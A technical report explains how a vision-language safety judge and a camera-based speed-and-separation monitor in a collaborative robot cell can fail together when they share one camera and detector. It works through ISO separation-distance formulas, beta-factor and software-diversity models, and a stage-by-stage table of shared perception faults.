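# Common-mode perception failures shared by learned and classical robot safety layers

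## The two safety layers and what they need to see

Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences. When they share a workspace with people instead, they need a safety layer, a part of the system that can slow, stop or veto motion to prevent harm and is separate from the part that carries out the task. The established kind measures distance. As robots have begun to take instructions from large neural networks, researchers have proposed a second kind, a learned model that examines the scene and assesses whether the planned action is safe. A common-mode perception failure happens when one cause, such as a stack of crates between a camera and a worker, makes both layers fail to detect the same person.

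### The example cell

An example is a small assembly cell where a robot arm on a bench picks parts from a bin and sets them in a fixture, while a worker comes and goes to refill the bin and carry off finished pieces. The only sensor for detecting people is an overhead colour-and-depth camera, which records a colour and a distance for each pixel. Its images go to two programs. One is a vision-language judge, a model that takes images and text and outputs a verdict on whether a scene or a planned action is safe. The other carries out speed and separation monitoring. It measures the distance between the worker and the robot, and slows or stops the robot before they can touch.

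The example cell is invented, but its parts are ordinary. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, put a colour-and-depth camera and a learned body-pose model into two working factory cells. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, ran speed and separation monitoring on a real arm with a stereo camera. Both teams also had another sensor to fall back on, which the example cell lacks. A laser scanner stopped the robot in the factory cells, and a combined radar and camera sensor double-checked the worker's position in the stereo-camera set-up.

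### What the judge takes in and decides

*HazardArena* (2026), a test of whether robot models recognise dangerous tasks, includes a very simple judge model. The judge receives a camera image, the task name, the instruction and the planned interaction, and returns a risk score and either ALLOW or REFUSE. The surrounding software forwards the robot's next action unchanged if the judge returns ALLOW and substitutes a refusal action if it returns REFUSE.

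Other judges do more than veto. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model either rejects the task outright or names pairs of objects that should stay apart. Other software then uses the depth image to turn each pair into a region of space that the arm steers around.

With Qwen3-VL-32B, the *HazardArena* judge caught 83.3% of unsafe scenes and wrongly refused 13.8% of safe ones. Given only the text, it caught 91.6% but refused a quarter of the safe scenes. Given only the image, it caught 24.2%. Much of the warning therefore came from the wording, as expected when task names like "spike drinkware" reveal the danger. These results are for dangerous tasks, so they do not measure how often a judge overlooks people. They do suggest a weakness, because a worker who walks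 into the cell halfway through a job does not appear in any instruction, and the judge can detect that worker only from the image.

The judge also cannot replace a distance measurement. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested whether three models could classify a robot as safely clear or in contact, and warn of imminent collisions. The best score on either task was 56% macro-F1, a measure that averages over the categories and penalises both missed cases and false reports. An expert human scored 74% on the same clips. Supplying depth images alone did not fix the problem.

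### What the monitor takes in and decides

Speed and separation monitoring needs the positions of the person and the robot, but it does not model tasks or hazards. The robot's joint sensors provide its position. In a camera-based system, the person's position comes from a human detector, which is software that finds people in sensor data.

In the pipeline that Bajrami and colleagues used to study worker movements, a neural network finds each person in the colour image and marks 18 points on the body. Tracking software then links the points from frame to frame, reads the depth at each point to place it in three dimensions, and projects the skeleton onto the floor plan. Every later step depends on the first, because the software has nowhere to read a person's depth if the network hasn't marked their body.

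Calculating the speed command from a distance d takes only simple arithmetic. The laser-scanner cells in the same study have an inner protective field ending at d_0 and an outer warning field ending at d_1. The team modelled the robot's speed as zero inside d_0, full speed beyond d_1, and (d − d_0)/(d_1 − d_0) of full speed in between.

This report calls the monitor the classical layer because of that fixed rule, but its perception may be as modern as the judge's. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that locates people with deep learning and sets the robot's speed from the result. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replaces the usual laser-scanner measurements with a network that predicts, from raw 3D points, where a collision could occur. Cameras are also common in this research.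 Of the 34 published works that *Perception and Computation for Speed and Separation Monitoring Architectures* lists by sensor type, 15 use ordinary or stereo cameras, alone or with other sensors. Another six use 3D time-of-flight sensors, which measure depth by timing reflected light.

### Why designers combine them

The argument for using both layers is that each lacks an ability the other has. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A distance-based filter cannot infer that the handover is dangerous. A model that reasons about meaning can flag the knife, but it cannot intervene quickly enough to prevent a collision. (The controller in Parma and colleagues' experiments updates 500 times a second.) Kim, Chen and colleagues therefore propose an architecture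 with a decision gate, which screens plans and sends bad ones back for replanning, and an action gate, which filters motor commands just before the robot executes them. In the example cell, the judge is the decision gate and the monitor is the action gate.

Each layer can make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when the layer does not register a person who is present, and a false stop occurs when it halts or slows the robot although nobody is at risk. False stops reduce output, as does justified caution. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, a standard monitor held the arm to 15% of its planned speed on average. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem of misses by making a layer stop whenever it is in doubt.

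How much trust a layer deserves depends partly on its certification. The maker of a safety-rated device has designed it, and had it assessed, to a functional-safety standard with a stated limit on how often it may fail dangerously. For machinery, ISO 13849-1 expresses that limit as a Performance Level (PL), graded from a to e, with e the highest. PL d, for instance, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 robot standard requires PL d for most industrial robots and PL b for small, slow, weak ones, and sets a minimum PL for each safety function in a robot cell.

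The camera, the cable and the stop circuit can all work without a fault while the software fails to find the worker in the picture, so a Performance Level does not measure how often the system detects people.

### The protective separation distance

How close may the worker come before the robot has to start stopping? The usual answer comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce the formula:

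S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the protective separation distance. S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and brakes, S_r is how far the robot travels before its brakes act, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C is the intrusion distance, which is how far part of a body, typically an outstretched arm, can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's.

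The formula is more binding now than it was in 2016. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) incorporated most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for robot applications and cells. Clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L covers the separation distance. Hartmann and colleagues report that the original formulas moved into Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

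Most calculations use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, which comes from a separate standard, ISO 13855. According to the trade outlet Drives and Controls, a 2024 revision of that standard adds rules for separation distances that change as people and machines move. But ISO 10218-2:2025 still cites the 2010 edition, and for dated references only the cited edition applies.

Suppose in the example cell the worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves towards the worker at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 s to stop, slowing at a constant rate. The remaining values are illustrative allowances.

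| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Worker's approach during reaction and braking | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | Robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | Reach into the sensing field before detection | allowance | 0.20 |
| Z_d | Error in the worker's measured position | allowance | 0.10 |
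| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | allowance | 0.02 |
| **S** | | | **1.21** |

The factor of one half in the third row assumes constant braking, during which the arm's average speed is half its starting speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* (Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues, 2023) uses the same simplification. More than half of the total distance comes from the worker's walking, which no improvement to the robot's accuracy can reduce. The total is realistic. In one factory cell that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the safety distance was 1.744 m, which they proposed cutting to 1.435 m.

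A monitor can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the measured distance d and solving for the fastest speed that still leaves room to stop. Parma and colleagues give the standard result, which can be written as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

where v_h is the walking speed, a the robot's braking rate and T_r the reaction time. Their settings are 1.6 m/s, 2.5 m/s² and 0.15 s, with C at 0.25 m. For a worker 2 m away these values permit about 1.4 m/s. At 1.21 m the limit falls to about 0.76 m/s, and at 0.49 m the robot has to be at a standstill.

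### The person who is not in the formula

Both versions of the calculation start from a person whom the system has already found, and no term allows for a person it never detects. Z_d covers only errors in the worker's measured position. Podgorelec and colleagues list low scanner resolution and imperfect alignment of the 3D points among the typical sources of this error. C allows for a hand that the sensor has not yet detected, but assumes that the sensor will detect it a little further in.

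The margins help little when the system misses the worker. At 1.6 m/s, the worker covers the 0.10 m of Z_d in about 0.06 s, or two camera frames at 30 frames per second. After one second unseen, the worker has walked 1.6 m, which is more than the whole protective distance.

If the longest time the detector briefly loses a person is known, an engineer can add it to the reaction time. In the example, each extra 0.1 s lengthens S by 0.26 m. This does not protect a worker who kneels behind the bin for half a minute, and neither does enlarging the protective distance, because the robot stops only when the detector finds somebody inside the zone.

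If the perception system misses a worker, the controller has no distance to compare under the speed rule. Unless the designer has added some other check, it treats the area as clear and allows full speed, as it would in an empty cell.

### The defence-in-depth assumption

Defence in depth places several protections one behind another so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. In the example cell, this approach assumes that if one layer misses the worker, the other will probably detect them. A joint miss, in which both layers miss the same person at the same moment, should then be far rarer than a miss by either layer.

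The argument for combining the layers supports this assumption less than it seems to. Kim and colleagues make a good case that a judge and a distance filter have complementary skills, and the knife example fits, since the judge can reject a handover that the monitor would allow. But those skills depend on the layers first perceiving the scene correctly. If the bin hides the kneeling worker from the overhead camera, the judge receives an image of an apparently unoccupied cell, with no visible reason to refuse, and the monitor has no distance to act on.

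There is also little direct evidence on how the two layers perform together. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three models offline across three robotic case studies and found that they can give useful warnings before unsafe events. It leaves combining those warnings with conventional safety mechanisms to future work. Separate scores for a judge and a monitor cannot establish how well the pair performs, because the second layer's value depends on how often it detects the people the first one misses, and a shared cause of failure can remove most of that value.

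## Why a shared cause of failure cancels the benefit of a second layer

Suppose the monitor in the example cell misses one approach in 1,000, and the judge does the same. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint miss in a million approaches. The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. Without that assumption the rule is

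P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(judge misses, given that the monitor has missed)

How much the judge adds depends on the last factor, the probability that it misses a worker whom the monitor has missed. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the judge catches 999 of every 1,000 workers the monitor misses, but if it is 1, the judge catches none of them, however well it performs on ordinary scenes.

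### Common causes, common modes and coupling factors

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from engineers in the nuclear and oil industries, who encountered it long before neural networks were used in robot cells. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, treats a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more similar items from the same root cause within a specified time. A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the items also fail in the same way. Cascading failures, in which one item's breakdown overloads or disturbs the next, are a separate category.

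Low sun shining into the overhead camera could make both the monitor and the judge register an empty cell, which is a common-mode failure. It could also make the monitor lose the worker while the judge detects the worker but wrongly places them out of the robot's reach. The cause is still common in that case, but the modes differ. The robot keeps moving in both cases. However, layers that fail in different ways give conflicting outputs, which other software could use as a reason to stop, while layers that fail in the same way give matching outputs that look like confirmation.

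A common cause has two parts. In his lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand defines the root cause as the reason an item failed, and the coupling factor as the reason several items failed together. Hauge and colleagues give the example of sand in a pipe. The sand wears out a valve, and it wears out a second, similar valve because both sit on the same stretch of pipe. In the robot cell, the sun is the root cause and the single camera is the coupling factor.

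Rausand describes looking for coupling factors as looking for similarities, such as the same design, hardware, software, procedures, environment or physical location. The two layers in the example cell share several of these. Designers have more control over the similarities than over the root causes. For example, they can avoid running both layers from one camera, even though workers will still kneel behind bins and stack crates in awkward places.

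### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on shared causes is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other channel. The model splits the failure rate into an independent part and a shared part. If each layer misses an approach with probability p, the joint rate is approximately

P(both miss) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

With p at 1 in 1,000, the results are as follows.

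| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Joint miss rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | same |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | 11 times worse |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 | 100 times worse |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times worse |

In the last row, the second layer adds no protection. The second row is perhaps more surprising, because a shared cause behind only one miss in a hundred accounts for most of the joint misses.

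Under this formula, better detectors also help less than they would if the layers failed independently. Cutting each layer's miss rate tenfold while β stays at 10% lowers the joint miss rate only tenfold, to about 1 in 100,000, instead of a hundredfold. Reducing β from 10% to 1% would achieve nearly as much without lowering either layer's own miss rate.

Engineers developed the beta factor (β) for hardware faults, but this section applies it to perception. A stuck valve stays stuck until somebody finds and repairs it. A human detector that misses a kneeling worker isn't broken, and may detect the same worker a second later when they stand up. Its misses depend on the scene, so β does too. The same pair of layers could have a low β in a bright, tidy cell and a high β in a cluttered one.

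Common-cause models also tend to assume identical channels, a limitation that Nero (2025) tries to remove in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*. A judge and a monitor may have very different miss rates. The rate at which both miss cannot exceed the lower of the two, so if the judge misses one approach in 10 and the monitor one in 1,000, both miss at most one in 1,000.

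### Beta values from industrial equipment

To estimate β in practice, Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and worked through the failures with operating staff. They recommend values two to four times those in the industry's 2013 data handbook.

| Equipment | β suggested from the field data | β in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|
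| Pressure safety valves | 11% | 5% |
| Shutdown and blowdown valves | 12% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 15% | 6% |
| Fire dampers | 20% | 5% |

All these values are above the range of 0.5% to 10% that, according to Nero, IEC 61508-6 gives for a two-channel system. IEC 61508-6 is part of the general standard for electronic safety systems. The samples behind these values are small, though. The fire-detector value comes from 65 dangerous failures among 5,921 devices, and for certain equipment, some installations recorded no common-cause failures while others recorded many.

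Engineers had assumed too much independence even for devices they had operated for decades. None of this equipment detects people, so the 15% figure is not an estimate for a judge and a monitor.

One incident in the study resembles the situation in the robot cell. During a fire, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. One hydraulic unit powered all of them, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in the lines. According to Hauge and colleagues, the reliability calculation should ideally treat such a shared unit as a separate component. The overhead camera is also a shared unit. If something hides the worker from the camera on one approach in 2,000, the joint miss rate is at least 1 in 2,000, whatever β the designer assumes for the two programs and however many more programs read the same image.

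### Why separate development does not make failures independent

Building two layers with separate teams, code and training data is not enough to make their failures independent, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were writing about several versions of a program running side by side, but their argument requires only that some inputs are harder than others.

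They imagine the whole population of programs that people might write for a given task. Let t(x) be the probability that a program picked at random from this population fails on input x, so that t measures how difficult x is. In the robot cell, x would be one approach by a worker, including the pose, the lighting and whatever stands in the way. The result follows in three steps:

1. Pick two programs independently. On a particular input x each fails with probability t(x), so both fail with probability t(x)².
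2. Average over all the inputs that occur in use. A single program fails at the rate E[t], where E means the average, and the pair fails together at the rate E[t²].
3. The variance of t, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, is Var(t) = E[t²] − E[t]². Rearranging gives the joint failure rate.

P(both fail) = E[t]² + Var(t)

E[t]² is the rate that independence would give. Because a variance cannot be negative, the average pair's rate is never lower than this, and it is equal only if every input is equally difficult.

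Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Each has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time. The coins' only link is the condition they share, which raises the chance that both land tails from 25% to 26%.

The excess is tiny there because 40% and 60% are close together. Detection of people can be far more uneven. Suppose 99% of approaches are easy, with a miss probability of 0.0001, and 1% are hard, with a miss probability of 0.5:

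- E[t] = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051, or about 1 miss in 196 approaches for each layer.
- E[t]² ≈ 0.000026, so independence would give about 1 joint miss in 38,000.
- E[t²] = 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025, so the actual rate is 1 joint miss in 400.

The true rate of joint misses is about 96 times the rate predicted by assuming the layers fail independently. When one layer misses a worker, the other has a 49% chance of missing them too, because almost every miss happens on a hard approach. Improving the layers on easy approaches would barely help, since even perfect performance there would leave the joint rate at 1 in 400. In a test made up only of easy approaches, each layer would miss just one person in 10,000, and the shared failures would not show up.

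In the limiting case, the worker is completely hidden, and t is close to 1 for any program that uses only the current image.

Compensating for shared failures by adding more layers of the same kind can take many layers. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs vote on the answer, and the target is fewer than one failure in a billion runs. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assume.

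The theorem describes the average over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair can do better or worse, and might even fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that t(x) is practically impossible to estimate for a new system, because that would take many independently developed programs. The model shows why multiplying miss rates is unsafe, but to find the joint miss rate of a specific judge and monitor, an engineer has to run both on the same scenes and count the scenes that both miss.

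### When different methods can beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Write these as t_A and t_B. The same averaging now gives

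P(both fail) = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B too. If those inputs tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If the hard 1% of approaches for layer A did not overlap with the hard 1% for layer B, and the other numbers from the last example stayed the same, each layer would still miss about 1 approach in 196. But both would miss the same worker only about once in a million approaches, compared with 1 in 400 when the hard cases coincided. Separating the hard cases therefore lowers the joint miss rate by a factor of almost 2,500.

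The comparison shows the value of what Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity, in which subsystems differ as much as possible in operating principle, inputs and technology. Their example is an aircraft with instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles. A judge and a monitor have less of this diversity when they start from the same image. An approach that is dark or hidden in that image is hard for both, which raises the covariance.

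### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities separately wrote the same program from one specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before running on a million more. The researchers compared each version's 241 outputs per case with those of a well-tested reference program and counted any difference as a failure.

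Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of the million cases. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases, given their individual failure rates. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far more than chance could explain. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

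Some of the shared failures came from shared misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been difficult, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest.

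The result drew sharp criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics objected that classroom programmers worked without a disciplined method, that the problem was too small to allow real diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which identical faults were rare.

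Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a much lower rate than in the earlier UCLA work with published figures. They added that the study cited against them had counted identical faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Such a count can miss shared failures. In Knight and Leveson's own data, programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code.

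Their strongest answer is a NASA-led replication with 20 programs, which used a development method close to the critics' own, had one of the critics on its team, and reached the same conclusion. The objection about students is stronger, but it also applies to the critics' experiments.

Combining versions still improved reliability on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never claimed to have shown that a second version is useless. When they simulated every possible group of three programs deciding by majority, the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, as Littlewood and colleagues report. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

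*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Five coding tools produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against a prediction of 115. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

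A change of supplier, model or programming language is therefore weak evidence that two channels will fail on different inputs. These experiments tested written programs, and whether the failures of vision models overlap as much must be measured separately. Testing also cannot easily justify assuming independence when the goal is a very low failure rate, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could.

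### The common-cause checklist in ISO 13849-1

Machine builders do not normally calculate any of this. ISO 13849-1, the standard behind the Performance Levels, has a checklist for common-cause failures in Annex F. A designer collects points for each measure and needs at least 65 out of 100. A half-finished measure scores zero. The measures and points below come from Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, a manufacturer's handbook. The right-hand column is an assessment of whether each measure would reveal that two channels rely on the same trained model to detect people.

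| Measure | Points | Would it expose a shared detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of signal paths | 15 | No. Separate cables can feed two copies of one detector. |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | Possibly, if the assessor examines the software as well as the hardware. |
| Protection against over-voltage, over-pressure and similar | 15 | No. |
| Well-tried components, with attention to ambient conditions | 5 | Unlikely. |
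| Use of a failure mode and effect analysis in the design | 5 | Possibly, if the analysis includes missed people. |
| Training of designers and maintainers in common-cause failures | 5 | Only indirectly. |
| Electromagnetic immunity | 25 | No. |
| Immunity to temperature, shock, vibration, humidity and similar | 10 | Unlikely. The examples do not include lighting or clutter. |

A design with no diversity can score 80 and pass. Without the 15 points for separation, it still reaches 65, the minimum to pass. The most points go to electromagnetic immunity, which matters for relays and circuit boards but does not affect whether the robot can detect a worker behind a bin.

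Festo's table does not name the edition it follows, and ISO revised the standard in 2023, so a designer should take the current wording and points from that edition. The checklist is only one of several requirements for reaching a Performance Level. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide to the 2015 edition, also covers component reliability, fault diagnosis, software safety and systematic failures as conditions. An assessor might catch a shared detector under one of those headings, but a passing common-cause score alone does not show that anyone has looked for one.

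The diversity item is the most likely to mislead. Festo's examples of diversity include pairing a programmable channel with a hardwired one and using components from different manufacturers. A vision-language judge from one supplier and a distance monitor from another could plausibly earn all 20 points. But if both use the same trained network to find people, they differ only in what they do after detection, and both will miss anyone the network misses.

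*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a shared failure in software that compared two catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. The software calculated each published count by two routes, using different languages and data structures, and would report success only if the results matched. All seven counts matched, but three were wrong, and the check missed all three errors. The worst was a count of 932, where the best later estimate was 220. Both routes had imported the same table of status codes, which was based on a misreading of the source.

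As Rovai notes, sharing definitions is worse than the situation Knight and Leveson studied. Two programmers can read one specification differently, but two programs that import the same definitions cannot differ on them for any input. Likewise, unless some random element separates them, two copies of one detector produce the same output from the same image, and β for that step is 100%.

A designer could record the problem in the failure mode and effect analysis by listing the detector as a single component that feeds both channels, as Hauge and colleagues recommend for the hydraulic unit. That analysis is worth five points, so a design without it can still score 95.

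## What the two layers share, from the lens to the stop command

In the example cell, information about the worker passes through eight steps before the robot stops. The camera looks from a fixed viewpoint, exposes an image and computes a depth for each pixel. Software uses a calibration to turn pixels into positions in the cell, finds people and tracks them from frame to frame. The computer's speed and clock determine how old the result is. Finally, a stop command has to reach the robot.

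The table lists one or two typical faults at each step. It covers a system in which the judge receives the colour image directly, while the monitor uses the image together with depth values and a neural human detector.

| Step | Example fault | Effect on the monitor | Effect on the judge | Could either layer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint and lens | The worker is outside the view, or dirt covers part of the lens | Finds nobody | Receives an image without the worker | Dirt, yes, with an image check. A gap in coverage, no. |
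| Exposure | The worker is very dark or blurred | Finds nobody | Receives a faint or smeared figure | Possibly, from the image's brightness or sharpness |
| Depth computation | Pixels on the worker have no depth value | Finds a person but no distance | None, if it uses only colour | Yes, both |
| Calibration | Somebody knocks the camera bracket | Places the worker wrongly | Almost none | Only by checking a mark at a known position |
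| Human detector | The network fails to recognise the worker | Finds nobody | None, if it does not use the same detector | Only the judge |
| Tracker | The software drops the worker's track | Loses the worker | None, if it does not use the track | Possibly both, because people do not vanish in the middle of a floor |
| Computer and clock | The camera software repeats an old frame | Finds an empty cell | Finds an empty cell | Yes, from the time of capture |
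| Stop command | The command does not arrive | Detects the worker, but the robot keeps moving | Same | The monitor, from the robot's joint sensors |

Faults that remove the worker from the image can make both layers fail. If the worker is still visible, a judge that processes the image separately has some chance of detecting them even if the monitor misses them.

### Viewpoint, lens and exposure

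An overhead camera covers less width at head height than at floor level. Suppose it hangs 3.5 m above the floor, directly over the robot, and its image covers 4 m of floor from side to side. At a height of 1.75 m it covers only 2 m, so the head of a worker coming from the side enters the image only 1 m from the centre. At the protective distance calculated earlier, 1.21 m, the image shows the worker only up to about 1.4 m, or chest height, and a detector trained to find heads from above would probably miss them. The judge might recognise the legs and trunk. But the image looks normal, so neither layer can detect that its coverage is too small.

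A camera that moves with the robot adds another difficulty. In one failure Wang describes, the robot had hit a wall, which filled its gripper camera's view. The vision-language model classified this as no collision, with the explanation that the robot's body was behind the camera. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which tests a learned filter for robot arms, describes failures in which the safety controller steered the arm out of the camera's view.

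A worker moving at 1.6 m/s covers about 5 cm during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, which is enough to blur a hand. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* found that models rarely recognised the unsafe moment itself, and suggests blur, rapid camera motion and occlusion as possible reasons. The models' earlier warnings help if the worker has been visible for a while, but a model has no earlier frames of a worker who steps out from behind stacked crates.

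Software can detect some of these faults from the image alone. Halos, NVIDIA's safety platform for robots, includes a check for blocked cameras, lost connections and changes such as dimmed lighting. The check raises an alert when the detector's output may no longer be reliable. It is not designed to detect a worker who crouches behind a bin in a clear, well-lit image.

### Depth and calibration

Depth cameras leave some pixels without a depth value. If those pixels fall on the worker, the detector may find a person whom the monitor cannot locate. The designer has to choose whether the software treats the missing distance as a fault and stops the robot, or discards the person, which turns a successful detection into a miss. The worker still appears in the colour image, so a judge that uses only that image is not affected by the missing depth. This is one of the few steps at which the two layers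 have different weaknesses.

A colour-only layer can also fail because it lacks depth information. In the experiments with latent safety filters, the main cause of poor performance was that the filter could not distinguish between the arm touching an obstacle behind it and only overlapping it in the image.

Calibration faults are harder to notice because every frame still contains a well-formed person at a plausible distance. If somebody bumps the camera bracket and tilts it by 2 degrees, the measured positions of points on the floor 3.5 m below shift by about 12 cm. That is more than the 10 cm the earlier calculation allowed for position error, and it could make the worker appear farther from the robot than they are.

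In *Monitoring RAS operation*, a guide from the CSI:Cobot project published by the University of York, Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that even a small calibration error could lead to a collision. They repeated the calibration of an overhead camera five times and found a spread of 5 cm. To compensate, they enlarge the box around each person and robot by up to 15 cm. This margin covers random variation between calibrations, but not the error introduced when the camera's bracket moves after the last calibration.

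### Detector and tracker

If the judge receives only the output of the monitor's detector, it inherits every miss. A judge that examines the raw image can still catch something the detector missed, although the same scene may be hard for both.

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system for a robot-run chemistry laboratory in Liverpool. The system uses an object detector called YOLO to find people and depth cameras to locate them. A vision-language model examines images from the same cameras to check whether a worker is wearing a lab coat or may have collapsed. When the system flags a possible accident, however, the model receives a map and chooses where the mobile robots should go. Pawns on the map represent the people detected by the cameras, so anyone YOLO has missed does not appear on it.

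The best results in those trials also depended on knowing where people were. One model chose acceptable positions for the robots in 4 of 10 simulated accidents when given a plain two-dimensional map, and in all 10 when other software supplied a list containing only positions clear of people and hazards. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested the system on recorded data and say that it is not ready for full-scale use as a safety system.

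A tracker can fill short gaps by predicting where a person has moved since the last detection. It cannot help with someone the detector has never found, and its predictions become less reliable as the gap lengthens. It can also attach a track to the wrong object. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which describes a filter that keeps a robot's gripper clear of obstacles, reports that this still happened under heavy occlusion despite countermeasures. If two workers cross paths beside the bin and one kneels, the tracker might confuse them and keep following only the one who walks away.

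### Computer, clock and stop command

Suppose the camera software freezes and keeps delivering the last frame, taken just before the worker arrived. Both layers receive a sharp image of an empty cell, and both allow the robot to move. A watchdog, which checks that a program is still running, would detect no fault in either layer. The fault would show up if the software recorded when the camera captured each frame and compared that with the current time. Ordinary delay causes a smaller error of the same kind. In an image half a second old, a worker walking towards the robot appears up to 0.8 m farther away than they are.

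If both layers send their stop commands over one network link, a broken link can block both commands even when both detections are correct. The result for the worker is the same as if perception had failed. The monitor can detect from the joint sensors that the robot is still moving, but it needs another route to the brakes to stop it.

At the output stage, one layer's miss can also disable the other layer. NVIDIA describes an arrangement for autonomous forklifts that load trailers. The forklift's own safety sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which slows it to a crawl, so external cameras watch the loading area. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the software finds no workers in the area, the software mutes the onboard safety system and restores it when a worker enters.

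When a layer that can only veto motion misses a hazard, the other layer can still respond. In the forklift arrangement, however, a miss by the external cameras could switch off sensors that might have detected the worker. NVIDIA's design also restores the onboard system when image quality degrades, and it acts only on events detected with high confidence. That requirement reduces unnecessary stops but could also discard an uncertain sighting of a real person. NVIDIA's description does not include a miss rate.

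### Classical monitors that begin with a neural network

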